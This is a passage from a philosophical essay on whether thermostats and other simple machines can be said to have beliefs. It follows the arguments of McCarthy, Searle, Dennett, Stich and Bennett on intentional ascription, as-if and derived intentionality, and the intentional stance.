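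McCarthy had already offered an alternative in 1979, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He thought it unclear which version was better, but recommended ascribing beliefs about the actual temperature if we want to allow for errors in the thermometer. Suppose an oven behind the wall makes the coil three degrees warmer than the hall. With the three-belief predicate, we can say only that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is OK. With the alternative, we can say that it believes the hall is at 20 °C when it is really at 17, and the householder can use the difference to work out how far to move the lever.

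The alternative also explains the lever better. If someone raises the set point from 20 to 23 °C, the three-belief thermostat can switch from "The room is OK" to "The room is too cold" although the room hasn't changed. That fits badly with the requirement that beliefs come from observation, messages or inference. Under the alternative, moving the lever is a message that changes only the belief about what the temperature should be. The mechanism supports this reading, since the lever's position and the curl of the coil are separate physical facts.

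### Which beliefs does it really have?

If several belief predicates are reasonably good, McCarthy said that a machine believes a sentence only when all of them ascribe it. He expected them to agree, and compared finding such a predicate to breaking a cipher. A codebreaker guesses a system that turns the coded text into plausible plain text. Nobody proves that the solution is unique, but people almost never find a second one unless the text is very short.

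A thermostat does so little that different sets of beliefs can fit its behavior equally well. Instead of "The room is too cold", one could say it believes "The coil is too cold". McCarthy could reject this alternative because he prefers predicates that apply to a whole family of machines, and many thermostats have no coil. But "The air at the sensor is too cold" applies to the whole family as well. If this predicate and McCarthy's are both reasonably good, they have no sentence in common, so by his own rule the thermostat believes neither. He argued that if radically different predicates were equally good for systems of practical interest, we would notice the ambiguity in what we say about our acquaintances. But acquaintances do and say a great deal, so this argument does not help with a device that has one sensor and one switch.

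McCarthy also had to explain what it means for a belief to affect what happens. To say that the boiler started because the thermostat believed the room was too cold is to suggest that the thermostat would have left the boiler off if it had believed something else. It is hard to say what the world would have been like in that case, because changing the belief would require warming the coil, perhaps by warming the hall, and that would change much else.

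McCarthy defines counterfactual statements within an approximate theory, a simplified description that treats a situation as a few separate quantities. Suppose that u = f(x,y,z), with f(1,1,1) = 3 and f(2,1,1) = 5. If x, y and z are all 1, it is correct within the theory to say that u would be 5 if x were 2, even if changing x in the real world would also change y. Similarly, two ski instructors watching a film of a student's fall can agree that the student would not have fallen if her knees had been bent, because they share a theory of skiing. For the thermostat, the quantities are its belief, its goal and its connection to the boiler. If its belief were changed to "The room is too hot" and the other two stayed fixed, the thermostat would not call for heat.

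In a 1976 draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy applied the same idea to his own remark that he could go skiing the next day but didn't intend to. He concluded that the remark was true in a sense that depends on the approximate theory, and that there was nothing abnormal about this. His claim about thermostats is best read the same way, as meant to be true, but only within a simple theory of beliefs and goals that we have chosen to apply.

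### Beliefs that differently built thermostats share

McCarthy's best argument for ascribing beliefs to thermostats concerns them as a class. In one thermostat a strip of metal bends, in another a liquid expands, and in a third the resistance of an electronic sensor changes and a chip compares two numbers. We learn little about one from a mechanistic description of another. But we can ascribe the same beliefs to all of them, since each believes that the room is too cold when it is, and then calls for heat. McCarthy says the belief structure has "greater constancy" than the mechanisms that measure and represent the temperature. He added this argument after the 1976 draft.

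This is a good reason to describe thermostats without mentioning their parts, but it does not show that the description has to mention beliefs. "A device that starts the heating a degree below the set point and stops it a degree above" is equally true of all these thermostats, and it belongs to the design stance. The belief description would be better only if it covered something the design description missed.

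### Repairing machines by their beliefs

In McCarthy's house, thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled when a central system sent hot water to each area. Another thermostat controlled when the furnace heated the water. When the upstairs became too hot, the household wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had *tried* to turn off the water but *couldn't*, because a valve was stuck.

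The mentalistic description classified the possible faults as two false beliefs, in different places, and a failed attempt. A heating engineer would have listed the same faults as two faulty sensors and a faulty valve. McCarthy's vocabulary was more helpful in planning a better system. The existing system was physically able to shut everything down and start again, as the family did, but it did not know that its attempt to close the valve had failed. A more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded, and would report failures and adapt to them.

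He also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace someone has cut. McCarthy wants to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because this may help a person fix it, since if the sensing works, the fault must lie further along. His structural definition allows this, since the coil still curls and uncurls as before. But the device no longer does anything that its beliefs could explain, so under the economy criterion it may count as no different from the stone. McCarthy's "excuse", as he calls it, is that we are entitled to think of the object as a broken temperature control system and not just as a collection of parts. This is reasonable, but it makes the thermostat's beliefs depend partly on what people built it to do.

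Ascribing beliefs is more helpful with a time-sharing system, a large program that divides one computer among many users. Such systems often ran for years, while people who had not written them kept making small changes. If a user's program won't run, the system may believe that the user doesn't want to run it, that the program has just run, that the user has no computer time left, or that the program needs something unavailable. McCarthy points out that one can often test these hypotheses with very little understanding of how the system works inside. The household could easily have managed without ascribing beliefs to the valve, but the user of a time-sharing system is in no position to give the mechanistic alternative, a statement about the contents of the computer's memory.

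### The thermostat that knows Grandpa

In 1983, McCarthy presented the argument to general readers in an article for the magazine *Psychology Today*. He planned to make a thermostat more and more elaborate until it became hard to describe what we know about it without mental terms (McCarthy 1983, *Notes on article for Psychology Today*).

In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the whole room is hot and make the bed too cold. He says the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. He admits that most people can understand a blanket control without the word "think", but says the word probably helps some of them.

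He then imagines a home climate controller that the thermostat maker Honeywell might sell in ten or twenty years. It knows what temperature and humidity each member of the family likes, and it detects who is in the room. When several people are there it works out a compromise, taking into account who has most recently had to put up with an uncomfortable room. It may also adjust the result for social rank, which it judges from how loudly people speak. The full explanation is in a technical appendix in small print. Someone who has not read the appendix and finds the room too hot might think:

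- it is trying to do the right thing but the valve is stuck, in which case it ought to complain;
- it considers Grandpa more important than me and is keeping the room hot in case he comes in;
- it has confused me with Grandpa;
- it has forgotten what I like.

A child could use these hypotheses, and each suggests a different action, such as calling a plumber or telling the controller that Grandpa is out. McCarthy adds that the designers would have used the same mentalistic terms in the specification, so the user's description would match what the designers set out to build.

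The invented climate controller makes his case much better than the ordinary thermostat, which can only start or stop the boiler according to a short rule. The climate controller can respond in many ways, and most owners will never know its rule. In his working notes, McCarthy makes a similar point about a computer that "wants" more paper in its printer. This means something different from the printer being out of paper, because the computer may ask early if it expects a long job or if the competent operator is about to go off duty. It may also be wrong about how much paper is left. He thinks "wants" is most informative when we can't say exactly what a machine will do to get what it wants. By that standard, saying that the ordinary thermostat wants warmth is barely informative.

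McCarthy thought describing a machine in human terms was a good idea when it lets us say something that we could not say as conveniently in another way. He did not defend every such description, and he writes that someone who says "This terminal hates me!" and hits it is being as silly as ever. He expected the practice to prove useful with machines that only experts, or nobody, understood physically.

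McCarthy gave two reasons why he kept using the ordinary thermostat. In his notes, he says that if we studied only machines that we could not describe physically, the mentalistic description would always seem mysterious, so it is better to begin with cases where we can compare the two descriptions. In an earlier draft of the magazine article, he draws a comparison with numbers. If we only ever thought about sets with one member, we would not bother with the concept of number, but once we have the concept, it works best if it includes one, and even zero. A thermostat is like the number one, and a stone is like zero. McCarthy (1990) used the comparison against "finicky philosophers" who held that nothing has any mental qualities unless it has a full human mind.

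Mathematicians count zero and one as numbers because doing so makes arithmetic simpler. Without zero, for example, 5 − 5 would have no answer. For the comparison with thermostats to work, McCarthy needed a theory of belief that is simpler or more general if it covers them. In 1979 he offered a list of criteria and described his axioms as illustrations only. He hoped formal work would supply the theory.

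## Is it simply false that a thermostat believes anything?

McCarthy hoped for a theory of belief that would cover both people and thermostats. John Searle (1980) replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs is false for that very reason.

Searle's article was mainly an attack on a view he called strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. He imagines himself locked in a room with a stack of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. People pass in more Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers may be as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Since he does everything that a computer running the program would do, he concludes that running a program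 is not enough for understanding.

Some AI researchers replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and would then contain the whole system. He also objected that the reply would attribute understanding to too many things, including stomachs, since a stomach can be described as processing information. He argued that a science of the mind must distinguish mental things from other things by what they are like in themselves. If the observer could choose, someone might count hurricanes as mental and people as not. He cited McCarthy's remark about thermostats as an example of AI researchers blurring this distinction.

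The Chinese room does not itself show that thermostats lack beliefs. It concerns what anyone can get out of symbols by following rules, whereas the hallway thermostat has no symbols, only a coil that bends as the air warms. Searle said that arguing against McCarthy was not the aim of his article. He still made three separate points against him:

- The study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. Searle says that he asserts this "without argument".
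- Real beliefs have features that a thermostat's states lack, such as content, conditions under which they are true, and degrees of strength.
- If thermostats did have beliefs, AI could not tell us what distinguishes minds from everything else.

### A fact that any theory must respect

We can reasonably reject a theory because it contradicts a plain fact. We would reject a theory of colour that implied fresh snow was black, even before finding the mistake in it. But this kind of objection persuades only people who already accept the fact, and McCarthy did not accept that thermostats have no beliefs.

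*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Searle's article with short commentaries and his reply. One commentator, John Marshall, suggested that science might overturn Searle's claim about thermostats, as it had overturned the claim that tables are solid. Searle replied that physicists had discovered something new about the inside of tables, whereas we already know all the relevant facts about thermostats. He accepted that his claim could be disproved, but said this would take a discovery such as that thermostats, by some miracle, had nervous systems capable of supporting mental states.

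Searle was right that nobody will find anything surprising inside a thermostat. But his claim compares thermostats with people, and we know much less about people. In the same answer, he admitted that neither he nor apparently anyone else knew how the brain produces mental states. Suppose neuroscientists found that Anna's belief that the hall is cold is a state that cold air causes and that guides her actions, surrounded by a great many other such states. Some people would then conclude that the thermostat has a little of what Anna has, though they had learned nothing new about thermostats.

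The AI researcher Marvin Minsky expected a future science of the mind to do without the concept of belief. Searle replied that such a science might well put people and thermostats on one scale, but that under our *present* concept of belief, people would still have beliefs and thermostats would not. Limiting the claim to our present concept makes it more modest and more plausible. Even the electric blanket company that McCarthy quoted put "think" in quotation marks. But the claim is then partly about what a word now means, and people sometimes have good reasons to change that.

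### Zero and one

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, argued that anyone who wants to formalise belief has to treat the simple cases along with the interesting ones. He supported this with the comparison to 0 and 1 that he later drafted for *Psychology Today*. McCarthy (1987), in *Themes from John Searle*, added that leaving out 0 and 1 would take "arbitrary and ugly rules", and that leaving out thermostats would take similar rules.

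The comparison with numbers works well against the argument that the present meaning of "belief" excludes thermostats. Euclid defined a number as a multitude of units, so by his definition one was not a number. Later mathematicians adopted a wider definition because it made arithmetic simpler, not because they had discovered a new fact about single objects. McCarthy could defend a wider use of "belief" in the same way.

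However, the narrower definition of number leaves some subtractions without an answer. McCarthy did not name any comparable problem for beliefs, such as a law that holds for people and would need an exception if thermostats had none. A narrower definition also need not be arbitrary. Biologists improved their classification when they stopped counting whales as fish. Searle proposes that only things with causal powers equal to the brain's can have beliefs. This is a principled way to exclude thermostats, but he could not say which powers these are.

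So Searle's starting point still stands after McCarthy's reply, but as a presumption rather than a proof. Anyone who says that thermostats have beliefs is asking us to extend the familiar word "belief", and should be able to show what we would gain.

### What real beliefs are like

Searle asks what it would take to show that the "hunk of metal on the wall" had real beliefs. The beliefs would need propositional content, meaning something the believer takes to be so, such as that the hall is cold. They would need conditions of satisfaction, which for a belief are the conditions under which it is true. They would need a direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. They would also have to be able to be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious.

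Some of these requirements are much harder to meet than others. The thermostat largely meets the direction-of-fit requirement, because its coil changes to match the hall's temperature and the boiler changes that temperature to match the lever's setting. It has no degrees of belief, because nothing in it corresponds to being more or less sure. But an engineer could build a controller that combines readings from five sensors, estimates a 70% chance that the hall is below 19 °C, and acts on the estimate. It would be strange if this were all a thermostat needed to have beliefs.

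Nervousness and dogmatism are too strict as tests for belief. Searle accepts that dogs have intentional states, yet a dog's belief that there is food in its bowl can hardly be dogmatic. The computer scientist Robert Wilensky made a related point in his commentary. He was not much bothered by the claim that a computer knows something, but found it a little harder to accept that it believes something, and much harder to accept that it feels love or pain. He noted that these states are all equally about something, but that they increasingly involve subjective experience. Searle's talk of nervous beliefs may likewise persuade readers by making them think of feelings.

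Content is a more serious problem, and McCarthy's reply to Searle does not address it. McCarthy can say that the thermostat's belief has the content "The room is too cold" and is true when the room is too cold. But he supplied that sentence himself, and Searle would ask what makes the state of the coil mean anything to the thermostat.

One possible answer is that cold air in the hall causes the state. Searle rejected a similar answer about robots. Some researchers at Yale had suggested that a computer would understand things if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that he could sit inside the robot, receiving symbols from the camera and sending symbols to the motors, without knowing what any of them were for. We can adapt this to the thermostat by putting a man in a closed box, where he presses a button whenever a lamp lights up. He doesn't know that the lamp lights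 when the hall is cold, or that the button starts the boiler. He could keep the hall at about 20 °C all winter without having any beliefs about the hall.

Donald Walter, a brain researcher in Los Angeles, attacked this way of arguing in a commentary about a thermostat and a philosophy professor. He wrote it as a dialogue between sentences from Searle's article and his own retorts. Searle had called it absurd to think that a man and some water pipes could together understand Chinese when neither does alone. Walter answered that a bimetallic strip and a furnace together keep the temperature within limits, though neither does so alone. Similarly, Searle sees, though his retinas and optic nerves do not. By the same reasoning, the man in the box may have no beliefs about the hall even if the whole heating system has some.

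Walter is right that a whole can do what none of its parts can. Searle's usual answer, that the man could memorise the whole system, doesn't help much here because a boiler can't be memorised. But while we can check with a thermometer that the strip and the furnace together control the temperature, no such check shows that together they believe anything. Walter's examples therefore defeat the argument from the man in the box, but they give no reason to think that the heating system has beliefs. Searle can still require a belief to have content, and a thermostat might still meet that requirement.

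### Would minds be everywhere?

Searle says that if McCarthy were right, most of the other machines in the room would have beliefs too, including the telephone, the tape recorder and the light switch. "For now the mind is everywhere," he writes, so McCarthy's theory cannot explain how minds differ from livers.

McCarthy replied that Searle had misunderstood him. He did not hold that all machinery has beliefs. The sentence Searle quoted is about thermostats and most machines "capable of problem solving performance", a description that hardly fits a telephone. In McCarthy's view, it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what somebody knows about it, which is sometimes the case with thermostats. His example is telling a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace.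 He considers this a proper use of concepts the child already has.

The explanation helps the child predict what the furnace will do, and it suggests that a lamp or a warm hand would have the same effect. A child who knows nothing about bimetal can understand it at once. But Searle could accept all of this. He agreed that we naturally say things like "the door knows when to open", but thought that we say them by metaphor and analogy. Metaphors can also be useful guides, as the electrician's talk of what lightning wants was.

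The candle therefore shows that the mentalistic description can be useful, while Searle was asking whether it is true. McCarthy had separated these questions in 1979, when he distinguished useful ascriptions from legitimate ones, but his reply to Searle gives a condition only for usefulness. That condition depends on what the person describing the thermostat knows. The child has no better way to describe it, but a heating engineer does. If this decided whether the thermostat has beliefs, it would have them when the child described it and lack them when the engineer did, and Searle had complained about this dependence on the observer. To avoid it, McCarthy would have to rely on his criteria for a good belief predicate, but he does not show that they exclude light switches.

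Even so, Searle's conclusion about AI doesn't follow. Bacteria and people both take in food, and biologists can still explain how they differ. Similarly, if thermostats and people both have beliefs, a theory of the mind can still explain what else people have. A light switch with a belief would have a mind only if one belief were enough for a mind, and McCarthy denied that it was. Searle's objection works against someone who proposes that beliefs distinguish minds from other things, but McCarthy did not propose this.

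Searle and McCarthy were closer than they seemed on what a theory of understanding should contain. Strong AI, as Searle defined it, holds that the right program itself explains understanding. McCarthy rejected this claim. He wrote that a program that understands restaurants is no more a theory of understanding than a man who understands them is, and can only illustrate one. He was unsure whether this complaint applied to Searle or just to some of the AI researchers Searle was criticising.

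### Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

In his reply to the commentators, Searle tried to explain why people say that thermostats have beliefs. He distinguished *intrinsic* intentionality, the aboutness a mental state has in itself, from ways of speaking that depend on the intentionality of observers. If someone believes that Jimmy Carter can win the election, that belief is about Carter whatever anyone else says or thinks. The German sentence "Es regnet" means that it is raining only because German speakers use it that way. Searle thought we talk about thermostats as believers because we designed them to do jobs that we would otherwise do using our own beliefs and desires. He concluded that McCarthy had confused these ways of speaking with claims about intrinsic intentionality.

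In this answer, Searle treated sentences and thermostats alike. In later work he distinguished *derived* intentionality, which words and maps really have because people give it to them, from *as-if* intentionality, which is not a kind of intentionality. Saying that a river wants to reach the sea describes it as if it had a desire, when it has none.

A thermostat has both derived and as-if intentionality. The "20" on its dial has derived intentionality because the manufacturer and the householder use it to stand for a temperature. The same could be said of the coil's position if someone has fitted a pointer to it and reads it as a thermometer. On Searle's view, the thermostat's *belief* that the hall is cold is only as-if, because nobody can give a device a belief by deciding how to read it.

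Dennett and John Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate derived intentionality with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, which we can take to mean that it has received a quarter. Some worthless metal discs put it into the same state. These cases count as mistakes only because the machine's makers and owners want it to detect quarters. If a company moves the machine to Panama, where standard vending machines cannot tell quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters, the same state means that the machine has received a quarter-balboa. Accepting an American quarter is now a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Similarly, if someone moves a thermostat from a hallway to an incubator, the coil position that meant the hall was cold now means the eggs are cold.

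Searle could accept all this, because he thinks that such machines mean nothing in themselves. But Dennett claims that the same is true of people. If a shopper memorises a shopping list instead of writing it down, he says, whatever stores the list in the shopper's brain has exactly the same status as ink on paper. In Panama, the meaning of the machine's state depends on what someone selected the machine to do. Nobody selected human brains for a task, but natural selection favoured brains that kept track of things like food and danger. Dennett holds that our intentionality derives from this process.

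One objection is that "derived" is used here in a different sense. A sentence gets its meaning from people who already mean something by it, but natural selection has no thoughts to pass on. If our intentionality comes from natural selection, at some point intentionality arose from something that had none. Searle could agree with that, since he thinks brain cells together produce beliefs by ordinary biological processes.

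Dennett and Searle still disagree about whether there is always a fact about what a person's belief is about. Suppose Jones, who has lived among horses, wakes up on a planet where a different species looks exactly like them, and he sees one of these animals through the window. Defenders of intrinsic intentionality say that he wrongly believes he is seeing a horse, rightly believes he is seeing one of the other animals, or perhaps believes neither. They think there is a fact about which of these is true, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact to discover, and that the same practical rules of interpretation apply to Jones as to the drinks machine.

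If Dennett is right, we can't deny that thermostats have beliefs merely because their intentionality is derived from outside. But this doesn't show that they do have beliefs, since a written shopping list also has derived intentionality and has no beliefs.

### What the disagreement is about

In September 1984, McCarthy and Searle prepared for a public discussion of their differences. In *Notes for 1984 Sept 4 discussion with John Searle*, McCarthy (1984) described himself as an adherent of the thesis that machines can *really* have beliefs and intentions. He therefore meant the claim literally, although he joked that Searle, as the proprietor of "the strong AI thesis", could always add some absurdity to it.

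Ten weeks later, in the Reith Lectures on BBC radio, Searle (1984, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*) recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy gave his usual three, that the room was too hot, that it was too cold and that it was fine. Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage, and promised a simple and decisive refutation of this and several other claims by AI researchers.

Searle's refutation was that programs consist only of rules for handling symbols, and that such rules cannot give the symbols any meaning. This applies to a thermostat only if the thermostat is a computer running a program. Searle says in the same lecture that anything can be described as a computer, even the pen on his desk, whose program is "Stay there", but he calls this sense of "computer" utterly trivial. In any case, the argument shows at most that a program alone would not give the thermostat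 beliefs. McCarthy's claim does not depend on a program, since he ascribes the same beliefs to thermostats with coils and thermostats with chips. The lecture, like the 1980 article, therefore gives no argument for Searle's claim about thermostats.

McCarthy and Searle agree on how a thermostat works but mean different things by "belief". Searle held that a belief must have its content in itself and that only something with the causal powers of a brain can produce it. He said that a nervous system would be evidence that a thermostat had beliefs. McCarthy counted a thing as having a belief when a good system for ascribing beliefs assigns it one. He never supposed that a thermostat had a nervous system and did not think it needed one to have beliefs.

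Searle and McCarthy disagree about this because they disagree about what a theory of mind is for. Searle wanted to know what distinguishes minds from everything else, and insisted on starting from the first-person point of view. McCarthy says in his notes that he prefers to ask "How does he (it) know?" instead of "How do I know?" He compares this to how logicians began to study mathematical theories as objects, using whatever methods were convenient. He wanted to take the same outside view of things that seek knowledge. A concept of belief that covers very simple machines may help with McCarthy's project, but it doesn't help explain what is special about minds.

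The two projects could coexist with a different word for each. McCarthy tried this in 1987. Because the objections, especially Searle's, were so vigorous, he wrote only of "weak" mental qualities, meaning inner states related to a machine's behaviour in some of the ways a person's mental states are related to the person's behaviour. Searle could hardly have denied that a thermostat has such states. But McCarthy ended his notes by saying that the distinction between weak and genuine mental qualities was not clear to him.

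## If the mechanism is fully known, what does talk of belief add?

Searle complained that on McCarthy's view a thing's beliefs would depend on who was describing it. Daniel Dennett's theory seems even more open to this complaint, because he defines a believer by how well others can predict its behavior. It is also not obvious what talk of belief could add for an engineer who can already predict what a thermostat will do from its coil and contacts.

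### How to predict a believer

To use the intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent and expect it to act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. In "True Believers", Dennett gives rules for working these out. We should normally assume that an agent believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has given it a chance to learn. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as that somebody lied to the agent. We start with basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, then add desires for whatever the agent thinks will help it satisfy them. We assume at first that the agent is perfectly rational, and lower our estimate if its behaviour requires it.

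If Anna has been sitting in a cold hall for half an hour, she has had every chance to notice the cold. She lives in the house, so she knows how to turn on the heating, and like most people she wants to be comfortable. Without knowing anything about her brain, we can predict that she will turn it on or go somewhere warmer. Such predictions are often inexact but still valuable. Dennett says that in a typical chess position, the intentional stance may not identify the opponent's next move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

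Dennett claims that a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" is simply an intentional system, meaning a thing whose behaviour we can reliably and voluminously predict from the intentional stance. Such a system believes a particular sentence if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief. In 1971 he had claimed only that we can explain and predict intentional systems by ascribing beliefs to them, not that they really have any.

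He also declines to begin by separating things that really have beliefs from things we merely find handy to treat as if they did. He thinks the sorting would never end, or that someone would have to end it by decree. His theory therefore starts without Searle's category of as-if intentionality, and he says the strategy works on clams, chess computers and thermostats, among other things.

### The lectern that wants to stay put

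If being predictable is enough, almost anything might be a believer. Dennett raises this objection using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett answers that the intentional stance doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose its belief and desire to fit. With people, animals and computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

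The prediction also fails as soon as somebody moves the lectern. If two students carry it into the corridor, it stays there, whereas an agent that wanted to be at the centre of the world would try to get back. We could say that the lectern now believes the centre is in the corridor, but we would again be choosing a belief to fit what had already happened.

If someone opens a window and the hall cools below 19 °C, the thermostat starts the boiler, as we would expect if it wanted the hall warm. By ascribing a few beliefs and a desire to the thermostat, we can predict what it will do on nights when nobody has watched it.

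But these predictions add little to what we already knew. To work out what the thermostat ought to believe and want, we need to know that it senses the air temperature, is set to 20 °C, and controls a boiler. Anyone who knows this can predict what the boiler will do from the design stance.

The belief description can even be less accurate than the mechanistic one. Dennett says that a thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it comes to believe that the room has reached the desired temperature. The hallway thermostat is set to 20 °C, but when the hall reaches 20 °C at 06:40, the boiler keeps running until the hall has passed 21 °C. We could correct the prediction by saying that the thermostat is slow to change its mind, or that it likes to be on the safe side, but we would know to say this only because we knew about the dead band.

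Dennett largely accepts this. He calls the belief description of a simple thermostat "a handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people without much mechanical aptitude, and says engineers can fully understand the device without it.

### A believer for the householder, a mechanism for the engineer

If a householder needs talk of belief to understand a thermostat and an engineer doesn't, the thermostat might seem to be a believer for one and not for the other. The same problem arises with more complicated machines. Dennett notes that even the cleverest engineers may be unable to think clearly about a time-sharing computer or a remote-controlled space probe without describing it as trying, wanting and believing, but a still cleverer engineer might manage it. Dennett agrees that it would be intolerable if the same thing were a believer from one observer's point of view and not from a cleverer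 one's.

Dennett's own earlier wording had encouraged this reading. In 1971, he wrote that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on the methods an observer uses to predict it. Ten years later, he wrote that we choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work if we did is an objective fact. An engineer who never thinks about a thermostat's beliefs does not make the householder's predictions any worse.

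This makes belief independent of the observer, but it weakens Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern. He excluded it because the stance gave *us* no predictive power we lacked, and what we lack depends on what we know. If all that matters is whether the predictions would come true, the lectern qualifies, because the prediction "it will stay put" comes true nearly every day. Dennett therefore needs a difference between people and lecterns that does not depend on anyone's ignorance.

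### What super-intelligent Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick extended the problem with an example that Dennett discusses. Suppose Martians arrive who are so intelligent that we are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict everything we do from physics alone. Where we see brokers buying and selling shares, they see particles moving, and they can calculate days in advance which ink marks will report the stock market's closing price. They don't need to think of us as having beliefs. If a thermostat has no beliefs because engineers don't need the idea of belief to explain it, it seems to follow that we have none either.

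Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors by phone. They can predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have moved his fingers in countless other ways, or another person could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been about the same. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett says, they miss a pattern in the world they are observing.

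Dennett imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen after a telephone call. Mrs Gardner answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to buy a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the whole journey, including how the car will brake at a junction to avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who did not think about beliefs and desires.

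Dennett points out that his own story is flawed, because a Martian who competes with a human already treats that human as having beliefs. He concludes that the Martians could fail to apply the idea of belief to us but could not lack the idea, because beings who predict and communicate must think of themselves as having beliefs. Another difference between people and thermostats is that engineers have to treat one another as having beliefs to learn what the others know, but they never have to treat a thermostat that way.

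In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes a pattern real using a picture made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, a much shorter message will do, even if it has to list a few stray dots as exceptions. Dennett says that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find it, so its existence doesn't depend on what the engineer or the Martian notices.

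A thermostat's behaviour has a real pattern. A record of whether the boiler was on or off in each minute of a day takes 1,440 bits. Given the temperatures at the coil, we can reconstruct that record from the three-line switching rule and the fact that the boiler was off at midnight. But the lectern's behaviour has an even simpler pattern, because it did nothing all day. A short description is therefore not enough to show that a thing has beliefs.

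In his reply to Nozick, Dennett added the condition that the patterns in human behaviour are describable from the intentional stance "and only from that stance". The lectern and the thermostat don't meet this condition, since we can describe the lectern's behaviour by saying "it does nothing" and the thermostat's by stating its switching rule. The argument about the Martians therefore gives us a reason to go on ascribing beliefs to people, but not to thermostats.

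### Is being predictable enough?

Stephen Stich doubts that any pattern in behaviour is enough for belief. In the reprinted essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) quotes Dennett's concession to him that our views about who has beliefs would be upset if some apparent people turned out to be organic puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich replies that on Dennett's theory this discovery should not matter, because the puppets would behave as they always had and we could still predict them from the intentional stance. If we would nevertheless stop calling them believers, our ordinary idea of belief must include something about what goes on inside.

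In a household version of the example, the case on the hallway wall contains only a thermometer and a radio, and a technician at the gas company reads the temperature and starts the boiler whenever it drops below 19 °C. A visitor could predict the boiler exactly as before, but if anything believes that the hall is cold, it is the technician and not the case. Dennett could answer that the thing whose behaviour we are predicting includes the technician, just as the puppets include their Martians. This is a good answer, but it means that we sometimes have to look at the mechanism to find out which thing has the belief.

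Stich's other main criticism is that people are not rational enough for Dennett's theory. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat. An ideally rational agent could not make that mistake, so Dennett cannot describe what went wrong in terms of the boy's beliefs if he insists on ideal rationality. Stich thinks that once Dennett allows imperfect rationality, he no longer needs the ideal. Dennett's advice to start with perfect rationality and revise downward is workable in practice, but it sets no limit on how irrational a thing can be and still have beliefs.

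For Stich, to say that someone believes the hall is too cold is to say that they are in an inner state similar to the one that would lead us to say "the hall is too cold". How similar two states are depends partly on what further conclusions they can lead to. Anna can conclude from her belief that someone has left a window open, or that the baby needs another blanket. The thermostat draws no conclusions, so on this account its state resembles her belief only slightly, in that cold air causes both and both lead to heating. Stich adds that how similar the states must be depends on the purpose of the conversation. This would explain why "it thinks the room is hot" can be a good thing to tell a child who is holding a candle under the thermostat, but can sound false in a discussion of what has a mind.

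### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett also thinks that the mechanism matters, but he does not require it to resemble ours. In his 1993 comments on Dennett, Bennett asks why we should ever explain behaviour by beliefs when we could explain it by chemistry, which is more exact and applies to far more of the world. He considers four possible justifications:

- Some human movements have no chemical explanation, but do have an explanation in terms of thoughts and wants.
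- Explanations by belief group together behaviour that chemical explanations would leave scattered.
- We often don't know the chemical explanation, and have to make do with beliefs.
- We need no justification, because we are free to describe things however we like.

Bennett says that nobody today believes the first of these. Our ignorance of chemistry justifies some talk of belief, but only until we learn more, and we already know how a thermostat works. He thinks that Dennett's talk of freely adopting a stance suggests that no justification is needed, and that this is what infuriates some people when Dennett discusses thermostats. In Bennett's view, Dennett has explained grouping better than anyone and should rely on it, but has never made it a rule.

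Grouping can be useful even to someone who knows a great deal about the mechanism. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) imagines a physiologist who knows almost exactly what state an animal's brain is in as a predator approaches. The physiologist can predict that the animal will move towards a certain tree and make climbing movements, but not whether it will grip tightly enough to climb it. Someone who knows only what the animal believes and wants may be unable to say whether it will climb, swim or lie still, but can predict that it will do something that improves its chance of escape. This example is more convincing than the story of the Martians because it doesn't need an observer who can predict everything. But someone who knows a thermostat's switching temperatures only roughly can still predict roughly when the boiler will start, and knowing what the thermostat "wants"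 would not improve that prediction.

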